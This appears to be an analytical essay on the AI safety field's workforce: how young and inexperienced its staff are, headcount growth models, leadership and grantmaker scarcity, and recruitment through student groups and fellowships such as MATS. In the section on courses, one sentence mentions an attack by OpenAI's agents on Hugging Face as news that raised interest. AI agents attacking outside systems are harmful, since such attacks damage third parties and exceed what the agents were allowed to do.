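The British government's institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, decided to track the total years of experience in its research team. The department's first AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to take the job. The *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* claimed over 50 years of collective experience after 11 weeks. Seven weeks later, Hogarth (2023) announced in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the total had reached 150 years.

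A total like this can't show how many senior people a team has. Three invented teams could all report 150 years:

| Team | Members | Total years | Average years | People with ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 people with 5 years each | 150 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 people with 20 years each, 25 people with 2 years each | 150 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 75 people with 2 years each | 150 | 2 | 0 |

Teams A and B have the same headcount and the same average experience, but only B has anyone with a long career. Total experience also rises with every hire, however junior. If Team A hired 30 graduates with one year of experience each, its total would rise to 180 years while its average fell to three.

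The technical team had just over 30 people in May 2024, so it probably had 30 or fewer in October 2023, which would make the average experience at least five years. That is respectable for a new government team, although a few professors could have supplied much of the total.

It also depends on what the Frontier AI Taskforce counted as frontier AI research. If it counted only work on large modern models, few people could have had more than five or six years of experience by 2023, and the team must have looked more like A than B. If it counted any machine-learning research, one professor might have contributed twenty years. Either way, the number measures experience in AI research, which a person could have without ever having worked on safety.

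The total was a fair measure of how much expertise the government had gained after starting with almost none, which was what Hogarth wanted to know. Readers would have needed a count of people above some threshold, such as three years leading a group, to learn how many of the team could lead research.

### Team leads and research directors

The evidence on the ages of research leaders consists of individual cases. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He was 26 in 2025, according to Innovators Under 35's *Neel Nanda* (2025), a profile in an annual list of young inventors and scientists. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives the same age.

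Nanda told Wiblin that he had joined DeepMind expecting to do research under someone else. He took over the team when its lead stepped down. He was 26 or younger at the time, with no management experience and no PhD. By the time of the interview he had mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom were working at major AI companies.

Xander Davies leads the red team at the AI Security Institute, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The New York Times gave his age as 25 in May 2026. According to his page at OATML, an Oxford machine-learning group, he was a member of the institute's founding team and set up its adversarial testing team. He must have been 22 or 23 when the institute opened in November 2023. He had studied computer science at Harvard, where he founded a student group on AI safety, and he began a PhD in 2024.

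Both men fit Owen's pattern, but two examples are not enough to estimate what share of team leads are in their twenties. Their youth is also part of why people write about them. Innovators Under 35 excludes older team leads, and team leads in their forties probably attract less notice.

The people above Davies have had longer or more varied careers. The AI Security Institute says its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, the Oxford professor Chris Summerfield, have "collectively led teams" at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Like "150 years of collective experience", that phrase doesn't show who led which team or for how long, but it does show that both had led research before. Irving may have worked on safety for much of that time, so his career is evidence of seniority but not necessarily of a late move into the field.

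Adam Beaumont, the interim director, clearly came from elsewhere. He was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and his official government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, mentions running an AI research lab and leading the response to terrorist incidents. Jade Leung falls somewhere in between. She led governance work at OpenAI and was the institute's chief technology officer by May 2024, less than five years after the date on her doctoral thesis. Hogarth, now the institute's chair, was 44 in May 2026 and is the only one of these five whose age The New York Times gave.

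Yoshua Bengio, known for his work on deep learning, is the most famous scientist connected with the institute. He won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. He sits on the institute's advisory board and chaired the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, for which the institute provided the staff. Scientists like him give a young field judgment and public standing. But advisers don't read junior researchers' drafts every week in that role, so an adviser adds much less to the supply of supervisors than a full-time research director does.

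At both organizations, a person in his twenties runs a team within a larger department that other people lead. Nanda said that at DeepMind a few senior people, including Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, deal with the rest of the company, and most safety researchers help by producing research those people can use. Davies had a closer link to someone above him, because one of his two doctoral supervisors, Yarin Gal, was also a research director at the institute in 2024. A 25-year-old can probably lead a team well in these conditions, but it is harder to say how he would do with nobody above him.

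### Founders and executives

Founders hold leadership positions from the first day, and some of them came out of fellowships. Apollo Research and Leap Laboratories, an interpretability company, both grew out of MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's co-founder and chief executive, was soon mentoring MATS fellows on ways to monitor AI systems.

MATS is another example. Its co-founder Ryan Kidd took part in the pilot program after a physics PhD, and neither his MATS biography nor BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* mentions any earlier management career. He therefore seems to have led an organization for about as long as MATS has existed. According to BlueDot's summary of the interview, the program has grown from 15 participants to 175.

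How common this is depends on the number of founders. The best attempt to compile the evidence is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field. Its author had been around AI safety for only four months, but ten people with more experience, including Kidd, gave feedback. The author warns that most of the material comes from a few sources, chiefly MATS and the staff of one large foundation. Where the review agrees with MATS, it is often repeating MATS's own claims.

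The review reports that 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 have founded an AI safety organization. If that share holds for the 446 alumni Kidd counted, about 45 people have founded one, though several may have started the same organization. The review includes a guess that a few tens of organizations begin each year across the field and that fewer survive. Nobody has published the founders' ages. Since the median MATS fellow is 27, many who founded an organization soon after the program were probably still under 30, but older fellows who had already managed people may have been more likely to start one.

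Many people in the field believe it has too few leaders. The review's author shares that intuition but found no systematic data, only anecdotes about a few organizations that had spent a long time trying to hire a leader. No incubator for new safety organizations had reported a shortage of promising founders. The author adds that a shortage could be hard to see from outside, because when a leader leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may fill the post out of a sense of duty. Nanda's promotion looks a bit like this, except that he seems to have been keen to try, and he thinks it has gone "reasonably well".

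One argument is that leaders might be scarce because of how the field rewards them. In a company or a political party, the people in charge usually have higher pay and status than those they manage, so others compete for their jobs. In AI safety, someone who founds or runs a nonprofit takes on more risk and responsibility than a technical researcher, often for no more money or recognition. People who could do either job therefore have little reason to choose leadership.

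The review considers the objection that many potential leaders are choosing between running an organization and working in operations, which pays less. According to the review, most people enter the field through programs that select for research ability, so their usual alternative would be research. The review also suggests, without a count, that many current heads of nonprofits are or have been researchers. If so, the field may be picking its managers from people chosen for their research ability rather than their ability to manage. Nanda similarly told Wiblin that supervising well is a very different skill from doing good research and that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst.

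The explanation is plausible, but a simpler one would fit the same anecdotes. If most of a workforce has only a few years' experience, few people in it will have had time to learn to lead, and leaders will be scarce however well the field pays them. To tell the two apart, one would need to know whether experienced people turn leadership jobs down or whether there are hardly any to ask. The MATS figure is slight evidence against the first explanation, since one in ten alumni was willing to take the risk.

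The only relevant survey is Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*. The forum brings together decision-makers from EA's main community-building organizations, and 25 of them rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy scored highest, averaging 6.8 out of 7, and respondents agreed about it more than about most other skills. Management also scored well, technical skills scored lower, and philosophical training scored lowest at 3.0.

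The respondents were answering for the whole EA movement, and on average they thought only about 27% of its money should go to AI. The organizers had also chosen attendees with a focus on EA's branding and funding, so technical researchers probably had little say. A high score shows that respondents think leaders are valuable, which they could think even if there were plenty of leaders.

The same survey provides a rough test of scarcity. Respondents estimated how much money would make up for leaving a typical role unfilled, and for having to hire their second choice. The averages were about $1.45 million and $455,000 for a senior role, and $272,000 and $89,000 for a junior one. Hiring the second choice therefore lost about a third of the value of the hire at both levels. If good senior candidates were unusually scarce, that share should be higher for senior roles, because the second choice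 would be a much poorer substitute for the first. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, because respondents found the questions difficult and their answers differed by factors of a hundred or more.

### Senior operations staff

Operations staff handle an organization's finances, hiring, contracts and offices. According to the review, safety organizations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they mostly want people who already know the field for jobs such as running a fellowship. They struggle most to find heads of operations and chiefs of staff. Without a good head of operations, an organization may be unable to take on more researchers.

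The evidence consists of unpublished data and interviews, including five conducted for the review with senior operations professionals. The review also includes secondhand reports that many general openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. This could mean that capable people are scarce, or that employers want an unusual combination of experience and commitment to the cause.

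A dispute in the comments concerned a similar question. The reviewer had written that almost no groups of candidates outside AI safety had experience of fieldbuilding, meaning the work of attracting, training and connecting people. When one commenter doubted this, the reviewer answered that such people exist but that employers have no obvious groups to approach and can't easily find them on LinkedIn. A second commenter called the claim astounding, since environmental, labor and religious movements have been doing this work for decades and many of their networks are on LinkedIn. This commenter suggested that safety organizations perhaps weren't looking in the right places, so on either view the problem is recruitment more than supply.

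MATS has hired some experienced managers. Its head of operations held senior management posts in nonprofits, universities and consulting, and became interested in AI through conversations with his son. Its chief of staff has 15 years of industry experience, ten of them building and leading research teams at Uber. Another staff member has been chief operating officer and chief people officer at fast-growing British technology companies. But MATS is well known, so recruiting is probably easier for it than for a new nonprofit with six employees.

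### Grantmakers

Grantmakers decide which projects foundations fund. The review quotes an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety. Together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would be responsible for $5 million to $10 million on average. Hazell says the teams are so understaffed that they often miss promising opportunities.

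Many grantmakers seem to start early in their careers. Hazell described his post at Coefficient Giving as his first real full-time job in AI safety after graduate school, and Jake Mendel, who works there, has written that even junior grantmakers can help develop its strategy for technical research. Nobody has published the grantmakers' ages or work histories, so the claim that foundations often hire junior people rests on accounts like these.

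Many grantmakers are new to their teams. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, so at least six of the ten had recently arrived. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period, so at least two thirds of its members were new. Some of the new arrivals could have had long careers elsewhere.

This differs from the usual career advice. 80,000 Hours suggests that a future grantmaker might first work in technical safety and rise to a management job at an AI company. The career-advice nonprofit Probably Good also treats grantmaking as a move to make from another career. They reason that a grantmaker needs a wide network, broad knowledge of the field and the ability to spot flaws in a proposal, which normally take years to acquire.

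Critics have been particularly worried about grantmakers who fund AI policy and governance, because few of them have done any advocacy themselves. One such grantmaker, asked about this for the review, defended hiring inexperienced people. The grantmaker argued that experienced safety specialists usually do more good in other jobs, that few candidates have both experience and a real commitment to the foundation's aims, and that experienced people from outside don't always work out. Because commitment and initiative don't depend on experience, the grantmaker thought it usually better to hire a young person with those qualities and allow time to learn.

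Finally, the grantmaker argued that advocacy experience teaches less than people suppose. It can take years to find out whether a policy campaign has succeeded, and even then it may be unclear whether the policy reduced any risk. Experienced advocates often disagree strongly about which of their own efforts helped.

That last argument is partly right, but it undermines the one before it. If advocates learn little from years of direct work because the results are slow and ambiguous, a young grantmaker will learn even less by funding them from a distance, so having time to learn won't help much. Advocates also learn things that are useful for evaluating grant applications, even without knowing which law will reduce risk in the end. They know what a campaign costs, how long it takes to get a meeting with a legislator's staff, and which promises in a proposal are unrealistic.

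The argument about what else experienced people could be doing applies only to those already working on AI safety. It is no reason to turn down someone who has spent fifteen years funding advocacy on public health or climate change. The review also notes that the grantmaker who made the case started young. Someone with that background knows the job firsthand but has an obvious interest in believing that experience isn't necessary.

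The case for young hires is stronger in technical grantmaking, where someone who left a research program two years ago may know current work better than a manager who stopped doing research a decade ago. Even for policy grants, foundations can hire a mix of young and experienced people. The field has only 30 to 60 grantmakers, so half a dozen experienced advocates would be enough to put one on most of the teams that fund policy work.

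## How rapid growth keeps a field short of experience

The AI safety field as a whole has grown more slowly than its grantmaking teams, but still fast enough that most people in it probably joined recently.

### Counting the field

The estimate of roughly 1,100 full-time workers comes from Stephen McAleese, who counted the field's workers in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and again in September 2025. He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time. His non-technical category covers policy, governance and advocacy.

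| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the two counts | Yearly growth he fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | about 300 | about 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical FTEs | about 100 | about 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 | 40% | none given |

For the 2025 count, McAleese searched for organizations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites himself. He looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn presence and research output and made what he called an intuitive guess at its FTEs. He also noted when each one was founded, which let him plot the size of the field for every year since 2010 and fit curves. An exponential curve fitted the technical side best. A straight line fitted the non-technical side, so his 30% growth rate there can only be an average, because adding the same number of people each year produces a smaller percentage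 increase as the total grows.

The non-technical field probably grew less than fivefold in three years, because some of the increase comes from counting more generously. A reader commenting on the 2022 post said that CSET, a think tank that studies security and technology, had well under ten safety-focused researchers, and questioned the figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. In 2025 McAleese estimated 20 FTEs at CSET and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre. Someone who works at the Leverhulme Centre replied that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. But some of the growth is real, since around 195 of the 500 work at organizations that opened in 2023 or later, such as the European Union's AI Office, with 50.

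The technical list has gaps and errors too. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that his group had 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese had put it at ten. He also pointed out that the list omitted many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed. The list includes only a couple of people who work alone. It also overcounts in places, listing one organization twice and including FTEs at MATS and similar bodies, whose staff mostly run programs.

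No count of the field for 2026 seems to have appeared. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, more than twice McAleese's 2025 figure of 50, but the institute has grown quickly since it opened, so the increase may be normal for it.

### A ceiling that needs no model

Anyone who has worked in a field without a break for T years was already in it T years ago. There can't be more of these people than the field had members at that time. Therefore:

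share of today's workers with at least T years in the field ≤ size of the field T years ago ÷ size of the field now

The field had 400 FTEs in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, so at most 36% of the 2025 workforce had at least three years in the field, and the share would be that high only if nobody had left. This limit doesn't depend on anyone's age or on how smoothly the field grew. It could be too low if some people left before 2022 and later returned, though there are probably few of them. For example, someone who worked on safety from 2015 to 2019 and returned in 2024 has about five years' experience but was absent in 2022.

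Because the ceiling is a ratio, an undercount doesn't change it if both counts missed the same share of researchers. If the earlier count missed a larger share, the ceiling is too low. McAleese's 2025 data include more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, although in 2022 he had estimated fewer than 50 for that year. One reader noticed that he kept raising his estimates for past years, and suggested that each new count includes people who had already been working on safety for years. Based on that pattern, the reader guessed that the 2025 count could also be too low by 50% to 100%.

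McAleese attributed the revisions to a longer list of organizations and a new way of estimating past headcounts. In 2022 he assumed that each organization began with one FTE and grew linearly to its present size. In 2025 he assumed that it had always been its present size, so he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010. This overestimates the field's past size. A reader who was around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing this kind of research, compared with about 50 in the new model, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high.

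The newer assumption also raises the upper limit on the share of the workforce with three years' experience. The organizations on the 2025 lists that existed by 2022 total about 700 FTEs at their present sizes, nearly two thirds of the 1,100. The true size of the field in 2022 was probably between 400 and 700. If it was 550, at most half of the 2025 workforce had three years' experience, and fewer after subtracting people who have left.

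The upper limit is lower for five years of experience. The listed organizations that existed by 2020 have about 380 FTEs at their present sizes, or 35% of the 2025 total. Most of them were presumably smaller in 2020, so probably well under a third of the workforce has five years in the field. The share could be higher if the lists miss many older groups, or if many professors had been doing safety research for years before anyone counted it.

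### What steady growth implies

Estimating the actual share, rather than a ceiling, requires assumptions about how the field grew and how many people left. The simplest assumptions are that the field has always grown at the same rate and lost the same fraction of its members each year. Nobody has measured the exit rate for AI safety, so the results below are calculated from assumptions and are not findings about the field.

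Let g be the growth rate and d the exit rate, both compounded continuously. A field that grows by 21% a year has g = ln 1.21, or about 0.19, and one that grows by 40% has g = ln 1.40, or about 0.34. If the field has N members now, the rest follows in four steps:

1. The field must replace the people who leave and also grow, so it takes in (g + d)N newcomers a year.
2. T years ago the field was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT), and so was its yearly intake.
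3. Of the people who joined T years ago, a fraction e^(−dT) are still there.
4. Multiplying these together and adding up everyone who joined T or more years ago gives the share of members with at least T years in the field, which is e^(−(g + d)T).

This is an exponential distribution, so the mean field experience is 1/(g + d) years. Dividing the share by g + d gives the number of people with T or more years of experience for each person who joins that year. The table assumes that about one person in twenty leaves the field each year (d = 0.05). The last column assumes everyone enters at 27, the median age of MATS fellows.

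| Yearly growth | Share with five or more years | People with five or more years per yearly newcomer | Mean field experience | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 15.6 | 20 years | 47 |
| 21% | 30% | 1.25 | 4.2 years | 31 |
| 40% | 14% | 0.37 | 2.6 years | 30 |

In a field of 1,100 people growing by 21% a year, about 330 would have five or more years' experience and about 265 would join each year. A field of the same size that wasn't growing would have about 860 experienced people and 55 newcomers a year. At 40% growth, there would be about three experienced people for every eight newcomers that year. Whether there are enough experienced people depends on how many juniors one senior researcher can supervise. Many people with five years in the field still can't set a research direction.

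The no-growth row overstates age, because a constant exit rate leaves some people working past the usual retirement age. About one in seven would have more than 40 years in the field and be over 67. This hardly affects the other two rows, where almost nobody has been in the field that long.

The community surveys are roughly consistent with these figures. Six of the 93 researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues (about 6%) had ten or more years' experience, and the formula gives 9% at 21% growth and 2% at 40%. In AE Studio's 2024 survey, only about 40% of alignment researchers had two or more years' experience, while the formula gives 46% even at 40% growth. The AE Studio sample may have been unusually junior, as suspected, or growth may have been especially fast just before the survey.

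### Where the assumptions fail

Growth has almost certainly been uneven. This does not affect the share of people with five or more years of experience, which depends only on the field's total growth over those five years and how many of the original members have stayed. But it does change the number of experienced people per newcomer, so one large intake can overwhelm a field that looks fairly experienced on average. Suppose a field of 100 people grows to 260 over five years. About 78 of the original members remain whether the field grows steadily at 21% a year or all of the growth comes in the final year. If it all comes in the final year, about 165 newcomers arrive that year, and there are 0.47 experienced people per newcomer, compared with 1.25 under steady growth.

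The exit rate of 5% is a guess, but it is close to one measured among chemistry professors. *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?* (Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash, 2023) used directories to trace the careers of chemistry professors at American universities with doctoral programs. Over roughly the 1960s, 1,245 of 3,250 left, or 4.8% a year. But these professors usually had tenure and mostly left to retire, while hardly anyone in AI safety is near retirement and many live on short grants. About a fifth of MATS alumni are not working in AI safety or security, though some of them may never have had a job in the field. Since the program is only about five years old, the true exit rate for newcomers may well be higher than 5%. With an exit rate of 10% and growth of 21%, the share of people with five or more years' experience falls from 30% to 23%, and there are 0.8 experienced people per newcomer.

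The exit rate may also change with experience. The formula underestimates the experience of those who remain if most people who quit do so in their first year or two, and overestimates it if labs or governments hire senior people away into other work.

The results for age depend most on the assumption that everyone enters at 27. The formulas limit only field experience, so a field growing by 40% a year could be full of people with long careers like Judith's if it recruited them.

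Suppose that a quarter of newcomers arrive at 42 and the rest at 27, and that both groups leave at the same rate. With growth of 21% a year, the mean age would be 35 instead of 31, but about 64% of the workforce would still be under 35, because the younger entrants take eight years to reach that age and only about 15% of them would have been in the field that long. People under 35 would be in the minority only if more than about 41% of newcomers were 35 or older. That is a high proportion for a field that recruits mainly through fellowships, but nobody knows how many older engineers the labs move into safety work each year.

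### The same arithmetic in older sciences

The link between growth and youth was familiar long before the AI safety field existed. Derek de Solla Price, a historian who pioneered the statistical study of science, remarked in the 1960s that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were then alive. The foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, a later edition of his 1963 book, notes how often people have quoted the remark. Price thought that the number of scientists was doubling about every 15 years. If scientists live for 45 years after starting work, their number doubles three times in that span, and seven eighths of all scientists who have ever lived are still alive.

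In *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Eric Gastfriend later checked the claim against data on doctorates in five countries and found that the number of doctorates had doubled about every 18 years since 1961. Assuming that scientists receive their doctorates at 27 and die at 80, he calculated that 90% were still alive. He had to extrapolate the early figures for most of the countries, but he expected this to matter little because those countries had produced few doctorates before 1999.

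The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton used the same doubling time of about fifteen years in their 1972 paper on age in science. They noted that scientists were multiplying far faster than the general population, according to a quotation in Science Surf's *Doubling time*. So science was already young because it was growing. But doubling in 15 years means growing by less than 5% a year. AI safety would double in under four years at 21% annual growth, and in about two at 40%. If 5% of members leave each year, the formula implies that 62% of members of a science growing at Price's rate would have five or more years' experience. There would be 6.4 such people for each yearly newcomer, about five times as many as in AI safety at 21% growth.

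Price did not expect his trend to last. In a passage that Today in Science History reprints, he calculated that more growth on the same scale would produce "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". AI safety is far from such a limit, since even 10,000 people would be a tiny workforce. The field would presumably run out of money, supervisors or people who want the work first.

American science has since aged. Blau and Weinberg (2017), in *Why the US science and engineering workforce is aging rapidly*, studied about 73,000 people with American research doctorates and found that the mean age of working scientists rose from 45.1 in 1993 to 48.6 in 2010. The mean for all American workers rose from 42.2 to 45.4. Clancy, in *Age and the Impact of Innovations*, reports that the share of scientists aged 40 to 55 fell from about half to just under 40% between 1993 and 2019, mostly offset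 by a larger share of older scientists. These figures leave out anyone without a doctorate, including graduate students, so they aren't directly comparable with a field where many people have only a bachelor's degree. Still, even in the scenario above where a quarter of newcomers are 42, people in AI safety would be more than ten years younger on average than these scientists.

Blau and Weinberg traced most of the aging of the scientific workforce to the baby boom generation growing older. They calculated the mean age at which the workforce would settle if rates of entry and exit stopped changing. The actual mean age was 4.9 years below that level in 1993 and still 2.3 years below it in 2008. They estimated that reaching it takes about 40 years.

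The steady-growth formulas assume that a field's age structure has already settled. Rapid growth makes AI safety settle much sooner, because new people soon outnumber the old. Under the formulas, any gap between mean experience and its settled value halves in ln 2/(g + d) years, which is about three years at 21% growth and about fourteen with no growth. AI safety may therefore be fairly close to the age structure that its recent growth implies, but if growth stopped, the field would take decades to finish aging.

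### If growth slows or speeds up

Chemistry is the best example of a field that grew quickly and then stopped. In the 1960s American universities hired three chemistry professors for each one who left, helped by Cold War research money and a surge of students. In the 1970s they hired 1.4, and in the 1980s fewer than one. The mean age of the professors rose from 39 in 1960 to 53 in 2010. Fons-Rosen and colleagues built a simulation to find out why. With hiring, retirement and the age of new professors held at their 1960s patterns, the simulated mean age stayed at about 39 through 2005. When only the hiring ratio changed as it actually had, the simulation reproduced about half of the aging. The rising age of new professors, from 32 to 36 on average, accounted for only about a quarter on its own. This is a working paper on one discipline, but it is good evidence that continued rapid hiring can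 hold down a profession's average age and that a slowdown raises it.

AI safety should follow the same pattern, and the table estimates the size of the effect under the same assumptions as before. It starts with 1,100 people in 2025 and assumes that 5% leave each year. Everyone in the starting group who stays will have at least five years' experience by 2030.

| Yearly growth, 2025 to 2030 | Size of the field in 2030 | People with five or more years | Newcomers per year in 2030 |
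|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 860 | 55 |
| 21% | 2,850 | 860 | 690 |
| 40% | 5,900 | 860 | 2,290 |

The number of experienced people in 2030 is 860 in every row because it depends on who was in the field in 2025 and how many of them stay, though a few former members could return. Growth after 2025 affects how many newcomers those 860 people have to share their experience with. Besides slower growth, the only way to improve the ratio much is to persuade more people to stay. If the exit rate were 2% instead of 5%, there would be about 1,000 experienced people in 2030, or 140 more.

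If the field stopped growing, its mean age would rise from about 31 to about 35 in five years and 37 in ten, assuming people still entered at 27. Something similar may be happening in the EA movement, whose survey respondents have been getting older. If growth sped up from 21% to 40%, mean field experience would fall from 4.2 years to about 3.1 within three years, but mean age would fall by only about a year because it is already close to the entry age. Mean age is therefore a poor warning sign of a worsening shortage, which would show up much sooner in the ratio of experienced people to newcomers.

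In its early stages, aging would probably help AI safety, although economists usually treat an aging scientific workforce as a problem because older scientists may hold on to jobs that younger ones could have and may produce less. Fons-Rosen and colleagues found that chemists' output of papers rose until about 40, stayed level until about 60 and then fell. If AI safety researchers followed the same pattern, most of them would still be becoming more productive. However, a slowdown in growth would make it harder to enter the field. In the no-growth case there is room for 55 newcomers a year, fewer than half the number of offers MATS made for a single summer cohort.

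There is weak evidence that growth is already slowing. One reader of McAleese's 2025 count thought the latest points on his graphs looked like the top of an S-curve. McAleese replied that the count didn't yet include organizations that would be founded in the last few months of the year. If growth does slow, the AI safety workforce might age as the computer science workforce did. Blau and Weinberg found that computer scientists were younger than other scientists at the start of the period they studied, and then aged considerably faster as a group.

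## Why most newcomers are at the start of their careers

Rapid growth explains why most people in AI safety have little experience in the field, but not why they are young, since a field could grow just as fast by hiring only people aged 50 or older. The low entry age must come from how AI safety finds and chooses newcomers, or from who wants to join.

### Student groups

University groups lower the entry age most directly, because nearly everyone they can reach is a student. Some of the best-known groups began as a few people reading papers together, according to *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026). Chin and Rodskog, who have both founded groups, claim that the strongest students often go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months.

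Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024, supports many of these groups through its Pathfinder program. At its launch, Kairos described its focus as the "early career talent pipeline". In 2025 it took over the funding of AI safety groups from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* puts the foundation's grants to student organizers at about $6.8 million for 2022 to 2024, though some of that went to effective altruism groups.

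Through the Pathfinder Fellowship, Kairos gives each group $500 to start with and pairs its organizers with a mentor who has run a group before (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). The mentor helps them draft a budget, and Kairos then pays for meals, rooms and similar costs. Another nonprofit holds the money and gives organizers a card with a spending limit, so a new group doesn't need to become a legal entity. Organizers also get workshops and dozens of articles on running a group. Some graduate students may receive a stipend.

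This model needs few staff because students do most of the work, including finding members, leading discussions and booking rooms. An extra group needs little more from Kairos than a small budget and some of a mentor's time. Kairos had only three employees in January 2026, although Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100 and Kairos was also running SPAR, a large research program.

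On its home page, *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*, Kairos lists 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries for autumn 2025 and claims more than 120 organizers and 40 new groups in total. It doesn't seem to have published how many students the groups reach. If each university had 20 regular members, which is only a guess, the groups would have about 1,000 members, nearly as many people as work in the field full time.

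Chin and Rodskog found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities, so there is room for many more. Starting a group usually takes a student who has heard of AI safety even though nobody on campus teaches it, knows that support exists and has the time. Kairos is now funding the two to search for such students. It has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work on all its programs and has grown to 12 employees. It now wants paid regional organizers who would each look after several groups, so this network of groups may need more staff as it grows.

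Fewer people have measured what the students go on to do. Kairos counted about 80 participants in its programs who went on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. An AI agent searched for participants' current jobs, and staff checked each result against a fairly strict definition. If those 80 people took their jobs over the two years since Kairos began, they would make up about 15% of the newcomers implied by 21% growth. But the count includes people from SPAR, so the groups' own share is smaller.

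The most successful groups place far more people than average. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues report that at least 15 members of their group found roles in AI safety in one academic year, which they call an outlier. If all 51 universities had done as well, they would have placed more than 750 people that year.

### Courses and part-time programs

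Online courses could attract people of all ages, since anyone can take one at home while keeping a job. Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution that he believed applications to BlueDot Impact were growing by about 370% a year, a rate he thought couldn't last. Without the students' ages, nobody outside BlueDot can tell whether its courses lower or raise the age at which people enter the field.

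SPAR is almost as easy to combine with a job. It pairs newcomers with mentors for three months of part-time, remote research, and in spring 2026 it offered more than 130 projects. Its latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. Many applicants said they became interested because of recent news, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. People of every age read that news, so the new applicants could be older than earlier ones.

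### Full-time fellowships

MATS, a full-time fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, provides housing and an office, while a third party pays the fellows through grants. MATS does not employ them, and Kidd thinks this is part of the appeal. A student can treat the fellowship as a summer internship, but someone with a salary may have to resign to take part, with nothing guaranteed afterwards. A room in Berkeley is also less useful to a person with a family.

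This probably lowers the age of fellows considerably, but the evidence is indirect. The best test would compare the ages of people in full-time and part-time programs that teach similar skills. MATS and SPAR would suit this comparison if SPAR published its participants' ages.

### Tests instead of work history

MATS's selection methods let people without an established career compete. According to Kidd, the program reviews CVs, gives coding tests and tries to catch applicants who use AI on the tests. Some mentors set their own tasks. Neel Nanda, for example, asks applicants to spend ten hours on a small interpretability project, using AI tools if they like, and present what they found. An 18-year-old with no degree or a 50-year-old with no published papers can do well at this.

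Tests may still favor younger applicants. In a comment on *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?*, Patrick Gruban, who was 50 and had first applied to EA organizations in his late forties, wrote that timed work trials seemed to suit people with more fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems quickly. Younger people tend to have more of it, while accumulated knowledge grows with age. Gruban was describing job applications, not MATS, and a ten-hour project puts less weight on speed than a timed test.

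The scoring formula for cohort 10.0 put some people with long careers at a clearer disadvantage. On the empirical track, MATS based 50% of the score on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. Software engineering made up 30% of the technical part. For Judith, the invented engineer, 22 years of programming could therefore directly affect only about a tenth of her score. Her two main strengths, software engineering and soft skills, would together count for about a quarter.

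MATS also multiplied each applicant's research score by 1 if their experience was directly in the mentors' area, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. A 50-year-old physicist whose research skills earn 8 out of 10 would have his score reduced to 4.8 if MATS classed his experience as distant, slightly below that of a student who earns 5 in the mentor's own area. That would lower his final score by 1.6 points out of 10, more than if his soft skills mark fell from perfect to zero.

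The rule would also penalize a 26-year-old with a physics doctorate, so it isn't based on age. It makes some sense, because a mentor has only a few months to teach each fellow. But research on large language models is so recent that most people with long careers spent them on something else. The multiplier therefore probably applies to older applicants more often.

### Does outreach to students explain the age profile?

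David Moss doubts that student groups explain the youth of the EA movement, because most people first hear of it in ways that are equally open to older people. The 2024 EA Survey asked respondents where they first heard of the movement and which factors were important in getting them involved. They could choose several factors and chose nearly four on average.

| Source | First heard of EA there | Important for getting involved | Important, highly engaged | Important, less engaged |
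|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 17.9% | 45.0% | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 59.2% | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 8.4% | 25.4% | 20.6% | about 31% |
| Local or university group | about 8% | 30.6% | 40.5% | 19.0% |

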